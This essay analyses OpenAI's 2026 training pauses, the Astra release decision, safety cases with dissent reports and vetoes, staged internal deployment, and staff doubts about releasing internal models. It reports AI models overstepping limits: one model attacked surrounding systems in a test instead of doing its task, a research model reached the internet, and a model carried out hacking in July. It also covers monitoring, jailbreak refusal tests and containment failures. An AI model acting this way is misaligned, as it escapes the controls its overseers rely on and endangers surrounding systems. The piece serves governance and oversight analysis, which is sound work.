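"Cannot rule out" is a good standard for this purpose. OpenAI delayed Astra without waiting for proof that it was dangerous, whereas it had waited for proof that GPT-4o was sycophantic. A precise definition also helped, because testers who found a new way to break into a hardened browser could show that their finding met it, while the testers who disliked GPT-4o's tone had no definition to cite. The delay may have been the first time a leading developer publicly slowed a model because of cyber risk, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026).

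### The pauses

OpenAI's 2026 pauses overlapped, and none of them stopped all its work:

| When | What OpenAI paused |
|---|---|
| Two weeks after the Hugging Face incident, disclosed on 18 August | Reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release |
| Until 28 August | Its largest planned training run |
| From 7 August | Work on Astra that did not meet the new security rules |
| 20 September to 1 October | Training and evaluation of its most capable models |

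In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), OpenAI described the first pause and admitted that stricter security had caused "great cost and delays" to its research. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing needed to run the monitored models. OpenAI also said it would revise its Preparedness Framework, which was designed around capabilities and release and gave much less guidance on the risks of training.

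On 1 September the company confirmed that Astra was Critical and judged it safe enough to release. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) says that the safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm", which accepts residual risk without calling it that. The evidence includes a test of attempts to trick the model into helping with cyberattacks, in which Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. In another test, OpenAI gave the models a chance to attack surrounding systems instead of doing their assigned task. Sol took that chance in 56% of cases, and Astra never did.

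These are large improvements, but readers cannot tell from them how much risk remains. OpenAI does not say in the post how many times it ran the second test, so "never" could be compatible with a rate of 1% or 10%. It also does not name the person who accepted the risk. The framework suggests it was the chief executive or his designate, and OpenAI could easily have said which.

The September pause began after a research model gained limited access to the internet and asked an outside chatbot a question. The monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person began investigating three minutes later, but staff took two and a half hours to stop the work, according to Nihon Jiji Shimbun's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026). In August, OpenAI had said it expected staff to pause an activity if they could not show within 30 minutes that a top-priority alert was false. If this was such an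 alert, they took about five times as long as the rule allows. The rule was meant for situations like this, in which people find it hard to stop expensive work because they are still unsure what has happened.

### The September guidelines

On 28 September, during this pause, OpenAI published *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. The company now thinks developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run on their most advanced models. Ideally these would be safety cases, meaning structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough for a stated use. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because it doubts anyone can yet make such arguments as rigorous for AI as for aircraft or nuclear power.

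Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* describes the process OpenAI wants to follow. After the team writes its safety case for a training run, someone else writes a dissent report, identifying weaknesses in the case and independently estimating the risk, and the team must respond. A group of senior leaders then reviews the case, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and each of them can veto the run. The leader in charge of the run is directly responsible for the safety case, and this counts in their performance review. If someone discovers a problem that could invalidate the case, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI must be ready to pause all affected runs.

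The dissent report is probably the best idea here. With GPT-4o, it would have required one of the uneasy testers to write down what was wrong and the launch team to answer. Its value depends on who writes it, because an employee who hopes to join the training team next year may not look very hard for problems.

How well the vetoes work could depend on whether each reviewer still reads carefully. Suppose a safety case has a serious flaw and a careful reviewer has a 50% chance of spotting it. If three careful reviewers work independently, the chance that at least one spots it is 87.5%. But if each reads less closely because the others are reading too, and the individual chance falls to 20%, the group's chance is about 49%, slightly worse than one careful reviewer's. OpenAI could reduce this danger by asking each reviewer to write a short opinion before seeing the others'.

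OpenAI was still putting these guidelines into practice when it published them, and some of the people best placed to do that work have since left. In their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, Korbak, Wang and Balesni say the company fired all three of them from its safety and alignment staff. Wang had co-led the safety cases programme, and Korbak and Balesni had worked on the Hugging Face investigation. They addressed the letter to the board committee and the Safety Advisory Group, among others, and wrote that former colleagues had become afraid to speak openly. They also deny being the source of a leak to the press.

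The letter gives only their side, and a company may have good reasons for dismissals that it cannot discuss publicly. Still, the September guidelines depend on employees writing candid objections to their bosses' plans. If those employees believe that unclear rules could cost them their jobs, their dissent reports will become milder, and leaders may conclude from them that the risk has fallen.

### The November stages

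OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, divides a model's life into three stages. In the research stage, staff train and test the model in isolation. In the second, employees use it for ordinary work, and it has access to the internet, internal messages and OpenAI's own code. In the third, OpenAI releases it to the public. Before a model moves to a new stage, it and its safeguards must pass a safety review.

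The middle review is useful because a company can easily start using a new model internally without deciding to, since no customer is involved and nobody announces a launch. OpenAI recognises that the move to internal use is a large change in risk. Yet Nihon Jiji Shimbun's summary says only that the Safety Advisory Group "may" check the decisions at each stage, under the board committee's oversight. A firm rule about who approves each move would make it harder for a model to enter everyday use on the authority of the first manager who wanted it.

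OpenAI also lets any employee propose that the company disclose an incident, and the Safety Advisory Group settles any disagreement. This would have given the two employees who sent emails before July another route, but only after something had gone wrong.

### Safety cases and system cards

OpenAI still publishes a system card with each major model. A card can contain a lot of evidence, but the reader usually has to work out why the results make the model safe enough. In a safety case, the developer must state the claim and the use it applies to, explain the reasoning and link each step to evidence. An executive can then disagree with a particular step.

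A system card can report that Astra refused 91.5% of the dangerous requests in a test, but a safety case must also explain why the other 8.5% are tolerable. Suppose the developer argues that a separate filter catches 90% of dangerous requests, so only 0.85% would get past both safeguards. This holds only if the two fail independently. If the wording that fools the model also fools the filter, as much as 8.5% could get through. Someone reading the safety case would know to ask about this, but someone given only the two test scores might just multiply the failure rates.

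*Clear, Compelling Arguments* treats system cards as an implicit form of the same work, because developers use them to list risks and what they did about them. Its main criticism is that AI developers' safety cases tend to begin too late. Aircraft are safe because engineers made careful choices throughout the design, and the paper contrasts this with a developer who tests a finished model and finds nothing wrong. A proper safety case follows the system from early development until it is retired. It also gives the risk owner a record of everything the developer did about each residual risk.

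The paper's example of a risk that an owner might accept is sycophancy. Training a model on human feedback makes it less likely to help with weapons but can make it more flattering, and the owner may decide the trade is fair. If somebody at OpenAI had made that choice openly in April 2025, they would have had to ask how much more flattering the updated model was. The launch process did not test for this, so the missing evidence would have been obvious. OpenAI's staff had been discussing the danger for some time, so they could have put it on the list of risks.

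But many safety cases for advanced AI would have left out psychological harm. The paper points out that some definitions of catastrophic harm start at thousands of deaths or billions of dollars in damage, which excludes most harm of this kind. A developer could have written an excellent safety case for biological weapons risk and still released the flattering model.

The paper discusses a more basic objection from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher. He thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on gathering evidence. Someone who has to argue that a system is safe will naturally look for reasons to think so. The paper accepts that a badly made case becomes "paper safety", a document that rubber-stamps a decision already made, but answers that a good one collects evidence about risks from the start. That answer is persuasive only if a developer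 sometimes changes its plans because of what it finds. OpenAI's dissent reports and vetoes are a sensible response to Greenblatt's worry. Outsiders could judge them better if the company published how often reviewers had used a veto.

The November stages could create another problem if OpenAI writes a new safety argument at each one, because a doubt raised at the first may be dropped before the last. The paper warns against splitting a safety case into separate parts for each phase, since choices in early training affect what happens after release. Staff could keep such doubts visible by extending a single case at each review.

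### Doubts among the staff

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many employees at both companies no longer believe their strongest internal models can be released safely. Both companies have models far more powerful than their public ones, and these have been hard to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the employees think the problem can be fixed, while others want training to stop. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

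"Many" could mean 50 people or 1,000, and those who talk to reporters may be more worried than their colleagues. Their doubts are still important evidence, since they know the models and have little to gain from calling them unsafe. OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow its releases, which leaves open whether the people who decide will see these objections in writing, with an estimate of how many colleagues share them.

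Anthropic replied that it may slow down or hold back, but rightly added that keeping a model internal does not make it safe. A company that keeps a model to itself protects the public from misuse, but outsiders remain exposed if the model escapes its limits, and they lose any benefit from using it. OpenAI never planned to release the model that did most of the hacking in July.
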